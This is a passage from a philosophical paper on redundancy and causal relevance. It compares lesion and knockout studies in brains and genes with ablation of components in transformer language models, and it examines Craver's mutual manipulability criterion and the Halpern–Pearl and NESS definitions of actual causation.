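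In *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, Zerilli considers how such dissociations can occur if, as much evidence suggests, the brain reuses the same regions for many tasks. Damage to a shared region should impair all of its tasks. Zerilli argues that redundancy explains the dissociations better than traditional modules do. For example, losing a region used in both reading and naming might impair only reading if another region could take over its role in naming. A selective deficit would then show where the backups are, and the region's normal work might be much broader than the deficit suggests.

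*Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025) still defends the modular view, using evidence from degenerative diseases to support a correspondence between functional and structural modules. But it also concludes that the systems behind cognitive functions always span both hemispheres, so the kind of compensation Zerilli has in mind remains possible.

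### Genes that seem dispensable

Geneticists can remove parts far more precisely than a stroke does, yet many removals still have no obvious effect. In 1999, Winzeler and colleagues reported deleting 2,026 yeast genes, one per strain. Only 17% of the genes were essential for survival in a rich growth medium. But when they measured the growth of more than 500 of the strains, 40% grew abnormally in either a rich or a minimal medium. A gene may therefore seem dispensable because the test was too coarse or the growth conditions were too favorable.

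Related genes account for some of the remaining cases. After a gene is duplicated during evolution, the two copies, called paralogues, may keep similar functions. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the yeast deletions that have no visible effect. Compensation was more common when the two copies were more similar. Albert and colleagues note that some biologists call this redundancy, although copies that have since diverged better fit the definition of degeneracy.

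Losing a gene may show no effect even when no other gene has taken over. Whitacre and Bender (2010) list other sources of robustness, including feedback in gene regulation and saturation in metabolism. For instance, if a cell has far more of an enzyme than it needs, losing half of it may hardly slow the reaction, and no other part has to respond.

### Sudden and permanent removal

A geneticist can permanently disable a gene or temporarily reduce the amount of protein it produces (a knockdown). The two methods sometimes give different results. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) found that knocking down the gene *egfl7* in zebrafish caused severe blood vessel defects, but fish with a disabling mutation in the same gene had no obvious defects.

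To check whether the knockdown was simply toxic, the researchers applied it to the mutants, which had no working gene left to suppress. The mutants were less sensitive to it than normal fish, so toxicity could not explain most of the damage. They then found a set of genes that were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. Adding the products of some of these genes to the knockdown fish reduced the defects. The mutated gene was important in normal fish, but the permanent mutation hid the effect of losing it by triggering compensation.

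El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) traced such compensation to the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which a cell builds a protein. This breakdown increased the activity of related genes. Mutations that prevented the gene from producing any messenger RNA did not trigger this response and caused more severe defects. The result of a knockout can therefore depend on how the geneticist disables the gene, much as the result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value.

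Neuroscientists have found the same difference between the effects of sudden and permanent removal, but they explain it differently. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats and a region called Nif in songbirds, which severely impaired the rats' learned movements and the birds' songs. But both skills recover without retraining after permanent lesions of the same regions.

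Researchers traced the problem in the songbirds to HVC, a region further along the pathway that controls song. Silencing Nif suddenly disturbed HVC, which could otherwise have supported the song without Nif. After a permanent lesion to Nif, HVC and the song both returned to normal within days. The sudden intervention had therefore exaggerated Nif's importance, whereas the permanent intervention in the zebrafish had hidden the importance of the part it removed. Neither kind of removal is a generally reliable measure of what a part normally does.

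### What carries over to transformers

Slow recovery has no counterpart in an ablated transformer, because the weights do not change during a forward pass. Repeating the same ablation on the same input produces the same response. Self-repair most closely resembles the immediate unmasking of a latent system, or the continued work of one that was already active. To imitate a permanent lesion or a knockout, an experimenter would have to continue training the network after removing the component. Any new backup might then result from the extra training.

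A large effect from ablating a component can exaggerate its importance. Removing a steady signal that later layers rely on may disrupt their work even if that work doesn't require the information the signal carried, much as silencing Nif disturbed HVC in the songbird experiment. A songbird's brain can adapt to the loss within days, but a network with fixed weights stays disrupted.

Bernard's warning about averages also applies. A component may be essential on some prompts and replaceable on others, so its average effect may not be typical of either set of prompts. The blood-vessel problem does not arise, because an experimenter can choose exactly which components to remove.

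In their analysis of simple biological networks, Ay and Krakauer distinguish a node's causal contribution to the intact network from the change in the network's function once the node is gone and the rest has reconfigured. This distinction is useful in all three fields. Researchers draw a similar one in transformers when they compare direct and total effects. In a brain or a genome, the change in function also depends on how long after the removal researchers measure it.

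## Does redundancy refute mutual manipulability?

Redundancy refutes mutual manipulability if the criterion is meant as a definition, because it would then exclude parts that are plainly working, such as a healthy kidney. Craver's own claim was weaker and leaves open whether most redundant parts are components, although it can be read as ruling out a perfectly dormant backup.

### What Craver claimed

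The experimenter intervenes on the part in the criterion's bottom-up test and on the phenomenon in its top-down test. According to *Explaining the Brain*, a part is relevant if it passes both tests and irrelevant if it fails both, which leaves the relevance of a part that passes only one undecided.

Critics often attribute a stronger claim to Craver, that failing either test makes a part irrelevant. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), state the criterion with "if, and only if". On this reading, a kidney is not part of the mechanism that regulates blood plasma if removing it makes no difference to that regulation and this counts as failing the bottom-up test. Craver and colleagues reply that the critics misplace a negation, turning Craver's claim that a part is irrelevant if it passes neither test into the claim that it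 is irrelevant if it does not pass both.

They are right about the wording, but the passage still implies a necessary condition. As Baumgartner and Casini point out, if failing both tests makes a part irrelevant, then every relevant part must pass at least one. The book therefore contains a sufficient condition (passing both tests) and a weaker necessary one (passing at least one). Redundant parts tend to pass only one test, so they meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

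Craver seems to have known that the sufficient condition would miss some components. According to Craver and colleagues, the book states the criterion, then gives counterexamples to the idea that a component must pass both tests, and calls the criterion only a starting point. They also say that the criterion could not detect redundant components from the beginning.

His exclusion of blood flow from the mechanisms behind mental tasks is harder to reconcile with this. A kidney gives the same two results as blood flow, since it is active while the plasma is being regulated and removing it changes nothing. Anyone who excludes blood flow because of these results must also exclude the kidney.

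A third experiment could distinguish them by stimulating the part, which Craver's bottom-up test allows as well as inhibiting it. Raising the blood flow in someone's brain would presumably not make that person perform the task, whereas making a kidney work harder should change the plasma.

### The verdicts on the two small systems

The choice of bottom-up experiment also affects what the criterion implies about the overdetermination system (output = A1 OR A2) and the backup system (output = P OR B, with B on only when P is off). The top-down test is to switch the input on and record each part's state. A1, A2 and P come on, so they pass, while B stays off and fails.

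| Bottom-up experiment | A1, A2 and P | B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part while the input is on | No effect: undecided | No effect: irrelevant |
| Force the part on while the input is off | Output comes on: relevant | Output comes on: undecided |

If removal is the only bottom-up experiment, the criterion doesn't count any of the working parts as relevant, and it rules out the dormant backup. But Craver's wording requires only that some change to the part alter the phenomenon. Forcing a part on satisfies this, so the criterion as written counts A1, A2 and P as relevant and leaves B undecided. Much of the apparent conflict between redundancy and mutual manipulability therefore comes from treating removal as the only bottom-up test.

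The 2021 revision by Craver and colleagues is stricter. To establish that a part is relevant, an experimenter must show that inhibiting it alters the output and that stimulating it produces the output, and she must also detect its activity when she supplies the input. A1, A2 and P fail the first requirement, so the revised criterion cannot identify them as relevant. It doesn't exclude them either, because it has no condition for irrelevance.

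Baumgartner and Casini argue that the revised criterion requires more than is needed to show that a part lies on a causal path from input to output. Recording the part shows that the input affects it, and stimulating the part shows that it affects the output. Inhibiting the part adds nothing to this argument, and inhibition is the only one of the three experiments that fails because of redundancy. Without the inhibition requirement, all three working parts would meet the criterion.

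Denoising is a convenient way to stimulate a component in a language model. It sets the component to a value that the component takes in normal operation, so the experiment also meets Craver and colleagues' matching condition.

Stimulation does not reveal one kind of redundancy. Suppose two parts, C1 and C2, are always on, and the output is x AND (C1 OR C2), where x is the input. Two neurons that supply the same steady signal to later layers would fit this description. Removing just one has no effect, forcing either on has no effect because it is already on, and the input changes neither. Both parts fail every test, so they are irrelevant by Craver's 2007 condition, even though the output requires at least one of them.

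Whether this is a counterexample depends on whether steady parts can be components. In 2007 Craver placed some necessary background conditions, such as a beating heart during a memory task, outside the mechanism, so he could have accepted that C1 and C2 are not components. In 2021 he and his co-authors counted a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, as a component although pedalling does not change it. By that standard C1 and C2 should count too, and the older condition for irrelevance is false.

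### Real primary and backup heads

Results for components of language models are seldom this clean. Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only slightly. But Craver's criterion doesn't specify a minimum effect size, so the name movers pass the removal test as a group.

The criterion doesn't specify a direction either. In the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues compared, removing heads that retrieve the right name made the models favour that name slightly more. These heads also pass, although a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that they hindered the task. Since compensation varies from slightly too little to slightly too much, it could happen to be exact in some model, and heads that do the same job would then fail, even though a part's relevance should not depend on such a coincidence.

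Unlike B, most backup heads are already active in the intact model. They respond to the names in the sentence and have some effect on the output, so they would probably pass both tests and count as relevant. But they would count because of their small contribution in the intact model, not the larger one they make once the name movers are gone.

Most components of a network affect the logits at least slightly, so a test that counts every small effect would include most of them. A researcher who sets a threshold to exclude components with slight effects may also exclude the backups, and perhaps the primary components.

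The matching condition raises a further difficulty. Craver and colleagues introduced it because a part driven to extreme levels of activity can have effects it never normally has. For example, stimulating one of the roundworm's touch neurons too strongly can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot. Craver and colleagues admit that their standard for a match is vague. On average, attention head 10.6 contributes about three times as much once the name movers are gone. If we forced it to contribute that much in the intact model, the contribution might be within its normal range on some sentences and outside it on others, and we can't tell which from the averages.

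### Treating the criterion as evidence

Defenders of the criterion can reply that it was meant only as a guide to discovering components. Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), reports that Craver told him he intended it this way. Couch objects that an account of how researchers establish relevance does not say what relevance is.

According to this reply, an experiment that fails to detect the primary or the backup doesn't show that either is irrelevant, just as a thermometer that doesn't register very low temperatures doesn't show that there are none. But the reply offers no way to identify either part, so researchers need other evidence. Craver and colleagues mention correlations, the order in which events occur, and anatomical facts such as whether two neurons are connected. In a transformer, all the connections are known, but there are so many that knowing them narrows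 the search very little.

Neuroscientists disagree over whether the prefrontal cortex is needed for conscious perception or only for reporting it. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, argues that they should use matched experiments to look for the parts of the brain through which one can manipulate consciousness, and that this approach suggests the prefrontal cortex belongs to the mechanism even if it is not strictly necessary. On this view, evidence that someone can remain conscious without a part of the brain does not by itself exclude that part from the mechanism.

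Baumgartner and Casini object that a criterion which is only sufficient for relevance can never exclude anything. Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations, which include all and only the relevant components, from bad ones. If failing every test doesn't show that a part is irrelevant, the criterion gives no grounds for rejecting an explanation that lists idle parts. Baumgartner and Casini are right that making the criterion only sufficient gives up one of its original purposes. A researcher can still treat repeated failures as evidence against a part, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the experiments could have detected a redundant part, which removing parts one at a time cannot do.

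### Choosing the conditions of the test

Craver's formulation also limits both tests to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". The relevant conditions are those in which P works if the question is why the intact system produces its output, and those in which P is gone if the question is why the output survives the loss of P. When P is gone, B comes on when the input does, and removing B stops the output. B therefore passes both tests and is relevant to the second question, but not to the first.

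The same approach can reveal the contribution of the primary, P, provided that the experimenter keeps the conditions fixed during the test. B is off in the intact system, so if she removes P and keeps B off, the output disappears. The approach cannot reveal A1's contribution, because A2 is on in the intact system, and keeping it on preserves the output when she removes A1. She would have to switch A2 off, which changes the conditions she was asked about.

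A heavier workload may reveal other redundant parts. Craver and colleagues note that removing one kidney might have an effect if the system were severely taxed. This test works when two parts share a limited capacity, but no workload would reveal A1 or A2, because either can always supply the whole output.

### Making a difference in some circumstances

A more permissive reply is to exclude a part only if it makes no difference under any circumstances. Baumgartner and Gebharter list this principle among the uncontroversial features of constitutive relevance and attribute it to Craver. It excludes no part of either system, because A1 makes a difference when A2 is off, P does when B is disabled, and B does when P has been removed.

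The principle also makes irrelevance much harder to establish. As Baumgartner and Gebharter explain, a researcher must show that no suitable intervention is possible. She can argue for this from theory or infer it from many failed attempts, but removing a component once without effect is not enough.

A test that requires a component to make a difference only in "some circumstances" would count too many components as relevant. After a stroke, a brain region may develop a role in reading that it did not have before. Because the region would make a difference then, the test would count it as part of the reading mechanism even before the stroke.

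A second danger is that a part might pass the different tests only in different circumstances. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two routes from input to output, one through a part Φ and one through a part Ω, and three possible background conditions:

| Background | Does the input affect Φ? | Does Φ affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| First | No, Φ is always on | Yes, if the input is on |
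| Second | No | Yes |
| Third | Yes | No |

An experimenter could stop the output by inhibiting Φ in the first background, produce the output by stimulating Φ in the second, and record Φ responding to the input in the third. Φ would then satisfy every requirement of the 2021 criterion, even though influence never travels from the input through Φ to the output. The example shows that the tests must all succeed in the same background.

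They recommend a different experiment, which they say easily handles the kidney case. The experimenter changes the input while holding the parts on one route at the values they would have had without the change. If the output still changes, the influence must have travelled by the other route. The table applies this to the two small systems. A2 gives the same results as A1.

| Part under test | Switching the input on | Switching the input off |
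|---|---|---|
| A1 | With A2 kept off, the output comes on | With A2 kept on, the output stays on |
| P | With B kept off, the output comes on | With B kept off, the output goes off |
| B | With P kept off, the output comes on | With P kept on, the output stays on |

Baumgartner and Casini exclude a part only if neither change of input affects the output in any background. Each of these parts has an effect in at least one direction, so the experiment rules out none of them, not even the dormant backup, B. This is surprising because B never comes on in the intact system. The result follows from keeping P off while the input is on, which happens only when someone has disabled P.

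The experiment requires the researcher to know the other routes in advance. This is easy with two kidneys, but in GPT-2 small, nobody knew which heads would support the answer until Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and measured the rest of the network again.

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory of constitution also covers redundant parts. On this theory, a phenomenon's constituents form a minimal set of its parts such that anything that causes a change in the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one member of the set. If the phenomenon consists in at least one of A1 and A2 being on, the set must contain both, because someone could switch on either one without affecting the other. They reach the same conclusion about the kidneys, though they allow that the two might belong to different minimal sets. They, too, hold that researchers can support the claim that a part is irrelevant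 only by a long, unsuccessful search.

### Placing the part between input and output

The remaining reply by mechanists changes what makes a component relevant. Totte Harinen proposed that a component lies causally between a phenomenon's input and its output. Craver and colleagues adopted this idea and interpreted it in terms of production, so that the input must help produce the part's activity and that activity must help produce the output.

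Redundancy does not threaten relevance in this sense. The input switches P on and P switches the output on, whether or not B would have stepped in. The same is true of A1 and A2, and of each of two working kidneys. On this view, experiments that look for a difference are one source of evidence about production, and Craver and colleagues can explain why that evidence is sometimes missing.

The dormant backup, B, still doesn't qualify as a component in the intact system, because Craver and colleagues regard betweenness as a relation among particular events, and B never comes on there. If someone removes P and supplies the input again, B does then lie between the input and the output. The allowance they make for the bicycle's bottom bracket doesn't extend to B, since the bracket holds the spindle in place throughout the ride, while B does nothing as long as P works.

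Baumgartner and Casini find the idea of betweenness ambiguous in a way that affects B. Betweenness might require only a causal path, where the part depends on the input in some way and the output depends on the part. B satisfies this. Or it might require a process that connects particular values of the input, the part and the output. Their example is finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose hair grows only if testosterone falls below a certain level, and the drug never lowers it that far. There is a path from the drug to hair growth, but no process ever runs along it. B is in a similar position while P is intact, although disabling P would be enough to start the process.

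Much of the compensation found in language models comes from components that subtract less from the right answer once the primary component is gone. This raises a different problem, because it isn't obvious that a neuron produces anything by ceasing to subtract. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that accounts of production have traditionally had trouble with inhibition, and they hope later work will deal with it. Until it does, the result of applying betweenness is clear for the name movers but less clear for part of what happens when they are removed.

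### Non-redundant parts of a sufficient mechanism

Couch proposes replacing the criterion with a definition based on J. L. Mackie's theory of causation. In Mackie's example, a short circuit causes a house fire. The short circuit was not enough on its own, since the fire also needed oxygen and something to burn, but together these conditions were enough and none was superfluous. This combination was not the only possible cause of a fire, since a falling lantern can also start one. Couch similarly defines a relevant part as a member of a set of parts that together suffice for the capacity in question but would not suffice without it. If A, B, C and D are present and only the first three are needed, D is irrelevant.

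In the small systems, the definition counts every working part as relevant. P's being on is enough for the output, so P forms a sufficient set by itself, as does each of A1 and A2. The existence of another sufficient set doesn't make a part irrelevant, just as a fallen lantern elsewhere doesn't make the short circuit irrelevant. B is off in the intact system, and its being off contributes nothing to any sufficient set, so B is irrelevant on that occasion. It is relevant whenever P is missing and B is on.

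However, Couch also describes irrelevant parts as those whose absence does not affect whether the capacity is present. A1, A2 and P are all irrelevant by that test, so his informal description and his definition disagree in exactly the cases where redundancy matters.

He anticipates the objection by discussing a person whose second kidney could take over the work of the first. He argues that the first kidney was still necessary "in the circumstances", because the circumstances are the events that actually occurred. In the same sense, flipping a switch was necessary for turning on a light even if the person could have sent a current to the lamp another way. This reply works for P, because B could have taken over but didn't, but it doesn't work for A1, because A2 was actually on.

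In the kidney case, Couch avoids this difficulty by taking the capacity to be the particular amount of filtering that one kidney does. Nothing else could have done that kidney's share. Researchers can similarly ask what produced one attention head's share of a logit, because the heads' direct contributions add up. But the output of the overdetermination system cannot be divided into shares, and a researcher who asks why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" wants to explain the whole answer.

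Jens Harbecke had proposed a related account in 2010, also based on minimal sufficient conditions. Craver and colleagues see some promise in both proposals for dealing with redundant mechanisms. They add that such conditions are easiest to state for types of mechanism, and that nobody has yet worked out how to combine them with an account of which parts were at work on a particular occasion.

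## Can definitions of actual causation that allow contingencies recover redundant parts?

Philosophers were studying redundant causes long before researchers began ablating attention heads. Many now define a cause by asking what would happen without it if certain other things stayed as they were. In the two small systems, these definitions recover every working part and leave out the dormant backup. They are much harder to apply to a language model, which has too many components to test every combination. They also concern single events, whereas a mechanism explains something a system can do repeatedly.

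### Dependence and chains of dependence

Actual causation is a relation between particular events, such as a throw and a bottle breaking. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C when E would happen if C did and would not happen if C did not. Mueller points out that interpretability researchers take this idea for granted when they ablate a component and look for a change in the output.

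The standard counterexample is two rocks thrown at a bottle. In overdetermination, the breaking does not depend on either throw. In preemption, one throw causes the breaking, but the breaking does not depend on that throw because the other rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Lewis accepted that causation can occur without dependence, and counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. This helps with some backups. Suppose P acts on the output through an intermediate part R, so that R = P and the output is R OR B, while B still comes on only if P is off. Removing R alone leaves P on and B off, so the output disappears. The output therefore depends on R, which depends on P. But in the backup system itself, P acts on the output directly, so there is no such chain. Chains do not help with A1 either, because A2 keeps the output on whichever part of A1's route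 we remove.

Chains of dependence can also count too many things as causes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

### Holding other variables fixed

Christopher Hitchcock (2001) and James Woodward (2003) asked Lewis's question under a contingency, which means holding other variables at particular settings. They follow one route from the candidate cause to the effect and hold the variables outside that route at their actual values. In the backup system, B is actually off. If we keep it off and remove P, the output disappears, so P is a cause. For overdetermination, they also allow a variable outside the route to be changed if everything on the route stays as it was. Switching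 A2 off leaves both A1 and the output on, and removing A1 then makes a difference.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential definitions of this type. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares versions from 2001, 2005 and 2015. All three describe a situation by variables and equations, as we have done for the two small systems. Let X stand for one or more variables with the actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an effect E if:

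- AC1: X = x and E both actually occur.
- AC2: changing X prevents E under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ only in AC2. The 2005 version has two clauses:

- (a) There are other variables W, a setting w for them and an alternative value x′ such that E does not occur when X = x′ and W = w.
- (b) With X back at x, E occurs even if only some of the variables in W take their values from w, and even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.

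The 2015 version replaces both clauses with one:

- There are other variables W and an alternative value x′ such that E does not occur when X = x′ and W keeps its actual values.

When the backup system's input is on, P is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. If we hold B at 0 and set P to 0, the output becomes 0. Since 0 is B's actual value, both versions count P as a cause. The same experiment measures P's direct effect. B's being on cannot be a cause, because B is off. B's being off is not a cause either, because switching it on never prevents the output.

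In the overdetermination system, the two versions give different results. Under the 2005 version, we may set A2 to 0, and the output then depends on A1, so A1 is a cause. The same argument makes A2 a cause. Under the 2015 version, A2 must stay at 1, which keeps the output on without A1. Preventing the output requires changing both parts, so the pair is the cause and each member is part of a cause. Halpern regards this as a possible advantage, since it distinguishes effects that need either of two events from effects that need both.

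The 2015 definition distinguishes the two systems, even though they give the same outputs under every intervention, because it also uses the parts' recorded values. This works only if the variables capture the difference. A description of the rock-throwing that includes only the two throws and the breaking has the same equations as a case of overdetermination, so Halpern and Pearl had to add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. In a transformer, the experimenter can record every component, but she still has to choose whether her variables are neurons, heads or whole layers.

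The 2015 definition can miss a working part if one redundant part controls another. Beckers (2021) discusses an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, in which a gang leader orders a subordinate to join him in a murder. Both shoot, and either shot would be fatal. If the leader had done nothing, neither would have fired, so the leader's action is a cause by itself. The definition requires a cause to be minimal, so the two actions together do not count as a cause, and the subordinate's shot is not part of any cause.

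The same could happen in a language model if an early head wrote the answer into the residual stream and also led a later head to write it. The 2005 definition would count both heads as causes, but the 2015 definition would leave out the later head, although its output alone would have been enough.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Beckers starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions (NESS), which underlies Couch's definition of a relevant part.

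Beckers calls a set of events directly sufficient for an effect if the effect follows whatever values the other variables take. Several steps of direct sufficiency can form a network from cause to effect. Roughly, X = x causes E if X = x and some other actual events are together sufficient for E along a network, but would not be sufficient along any part of that network if x were replaced with some other value.

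In the overdetermination system, A1 being on is directly sufficient for the output, whatever A2 does, but A1 being off is not. A1 is therefore a cause, and so are A2 and P. B being off is not a cause, because the output would be at least as certain if B were on.

Beckers compares twelve definitions built from different notions of sufficiency and necessity. He proves that Halpern's 2015 definition is equivalent to one of them, which uses a weaker notion of sufficiency and considers only the actual circumstances. The 2001 and 2005 versions are not equivalent to any of the twelve. Beckers prefers his own definition partly because it counts the subordinate in the murder example as a cause.

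| Definition | A1 and A2 | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | Neither is a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Each is a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Each is part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Beckers | Each is a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

All three repairs therefore recover the parts that a single removal misses.

### Redundancy in trained networks

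Mueller brought this literature to interpretability. He warns of the danger of missing redundant components, and also points out that two features might look redundant only because the data are narrow. For example, a feature that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might both help a model predict country names, but more varied text could reveal the difference. He therefore recommends using diverse data, switching components on as well as off, and searching greedily over sets of components if necessary.

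Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses redundant components could then consistently miss the same kinds of information.

He also argues that dependence in neural networks is usually not transitive. One neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, yet the first may have almost no effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels the second's influence. Such compensation is one reason why transitivity fails. According to Mueller, transitivity is more likely if all the first component's effects must pass through the second, as when the second is the whole residual stream, but we cannot assume this for single heads or neurons.

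Mueller uses Pythia 70M, a small language model, to show what a search can miss when it ignores local effects. Earlier researchers had broken the model's activity into features, which are learned patterns that are often easier to interpret than neurons, and looked for those that helped it continue numbered lists. They found a fourth-layer feature for "the next item", but none of the features that produced it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer. He found features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second and for increasing sequences in the third. He also found a feature for numbered citations, which may have appeared only because of the text chosen. Including every local effect would make the explanation too long to be useful.

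Mueller considers other theories of causation, including one in which a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. He concludes that researchers should keep using counterfactuals because they can intervene on any part of a network.

He conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have since reported something close to it in GPT-2 small, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They found one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compared their connections. They classified a connection that appeared only in the denoising circuit as part of an OR gate, where any one of several inputs is enough. Removing one such connection had little effect on the model's output on the indirect-object task. The connections into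 each OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function.

A primary component with a complete backup would also pass the denoising test and fail the noising test. But a dormant backup would fail both tests, so the pair would not be detected as an OR gate with two inputs. Overdetermination is therefore a plausible explanation of these gates.

However, the classification is uncertain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if one circuit has many more connections than the other, some connections whose effects add up (additive connections) will be misclassified as parts of AND or OR gates. They tried to prevent this by giving both circuits the same number of connections, but the proportion of OR connections still depended strongly on the search method. Additive connections contributed considerably more to the output than the other two types, which supports Mueller's expectation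 that the effects of components pushing towards the same answer often add up.

Redundancy also made the search results less stable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds. For one method on the indirect-object task, pairs of 1,000-connection circuits found by noising alone differed by about 90 more connections than pairs found by noising and denoising together. If either of two connections is enough, a search for a small sufficient circuit may keep a different one each time.

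The evidence from larger models is weaker. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that, in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, ablating single heads identified circuits soon after they formed but no longer did so by the end of training. The paper attributes this to redundant copies. But backups that activate after an ablation would have the same effect, so the result does not specifically support overdetermination.

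*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses "redundancy" for a different pattern from overdetermination. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity, ablating several features from the same biological pathway together had less effect than the sum of their separate ablations. In the overdetermination system, removing either part alone has no effect but removing both does, so the joint effect is greater than the sum.

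### Contingencies that admit too much

If a definition allows enough changes elsewhere, almost anything can make a difference. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, reports that the first Halpern–Pearl definition, from 2001, counted too many things as causes for this reason. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The second clause of the 2005 version was meant to exclude such cases.

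Some problems remain. Suppose that 17 people vote for one candidate, two for a second and nobody for a third. The 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts even the two opposing votes as causes of the winner's victory. This is because it allows a contingency in which eight of the winner's supporters choose the third candidate, making the result 9–2–8. If one of the second candidate's voters then also switched to the third, the vote would be tied.

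Attention heads resemble voters, since each can raise the logits of several tokens. A head that raises the logit of "John" might count as a cause of the answer "Mary" merely because it did not raise the logit of some third name. The 2015 version does not count opposing votes as causes, because it does not let us change how the other people voted.

One could instead keep the permissive definition and grade the causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes Chockler and Halpern's measure, which sets a candidate cause's degree of responsibility at 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the effect depends on the candidate. P has a responsibility of 1, because B can stay as it is, while A1 and A2 have ½ each. But in the election, each of the winner's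 supporters gets 1/8 and each opponent gets 1/9, so the measure barely distinguishes support from opposition.

Interpretability researchers have used criteria more permissive than any of the three repairs in the table. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a parameter is relevant to a behaviour if changing it affects that behaviour under at least one ablation of the model. Like Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, this includes dormant backups, since changing B affects the behaviour once P is ablated.

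Even the 2015 definition has trouble with components that cancel each other. In an example Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because survival depends on the antidote if we hold the poison fixed. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway.

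McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure has the same structure, since a second component cancels the u that the first one adds. If we hold the second at −u and remove the first, the total changes from 0 to −u. The first component is therefore a cause of the total being 0, even though it has no total effect. This result is reasonable for listing the active components, but misleading for finding out which of them supports the answer.

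Halpern and Hitchcock suggest considering only contingencies that are at least as normal as what actually happened. This rule might exclude P as well. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again, so the train would have arrived either way. If the model has a variable for each track, we can hold the left-hand track empty. The train then wouldn't arrive if the switch were left unflipped, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. Halpern rejects this conclusion because it would be abnormal for the train to avoid the left-hand track when the switch is set to it.

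But the backup system has essentially the same equations, with P in place of the flip and B in place of the left-hand track. When the input is on and P is off, it is just as abnormal for B to stay off. We may still want to count P as a cause because it helps produce the output, while the switch only selects a route. That reason comes from what we know about how the parts work, not from the contingency or a rule about normality.

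### Which alternative values are allowed?

Components of a network have a range of values, so the verdict can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, her action alone is a cause under the 2015 definition, and Jane's is not even part of one. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have died either way. Only changing both actions would have saved him, so Jane's action becomes part of a cause, although what she and Julie actually did is the same. Dyrkolbotn notes that the NESS test has the same problem, whereas the first two Halpern–Pearl definitions count Jane's action in both cases.

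In an ablation experiment, the available alternatives are the replacement values. Suppose that one head adds 0.5 to a sum, another adds 1, and the model gives the right answer if the sum is at least 1. Under zero ablation, removing the stronger head alone makes the answer wrong, so the weaker head is not part of a cause. If resample ablation instead replaces the stronger head's contribution with 0.5, the answer stays right until we also change the weaker head, so the weaker head counts as part of a cause. The definition does not specify which replacement is right. For components held fixed, however, the 2015 version requires the values recorded on the same input.

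Urbaniak and colleagues give each candidate cause a score instead of a yes or no, by averaging over a range of alternative values and over many choices of which variables to hold fixed. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is a cause by Halpern's definition. But the analyst has to choose the weights for the average, and a part that matters in only a few settings may get a very low score.

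### The cost of searching

An exact search has to consider three options for each variable: changing it as part of the candidate cause, holding it at its actual value, or letting it follow its equation. With *n* variables, there are up to 3^*n* combinations. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 5 × 10^68, even with only one alternative value per head.

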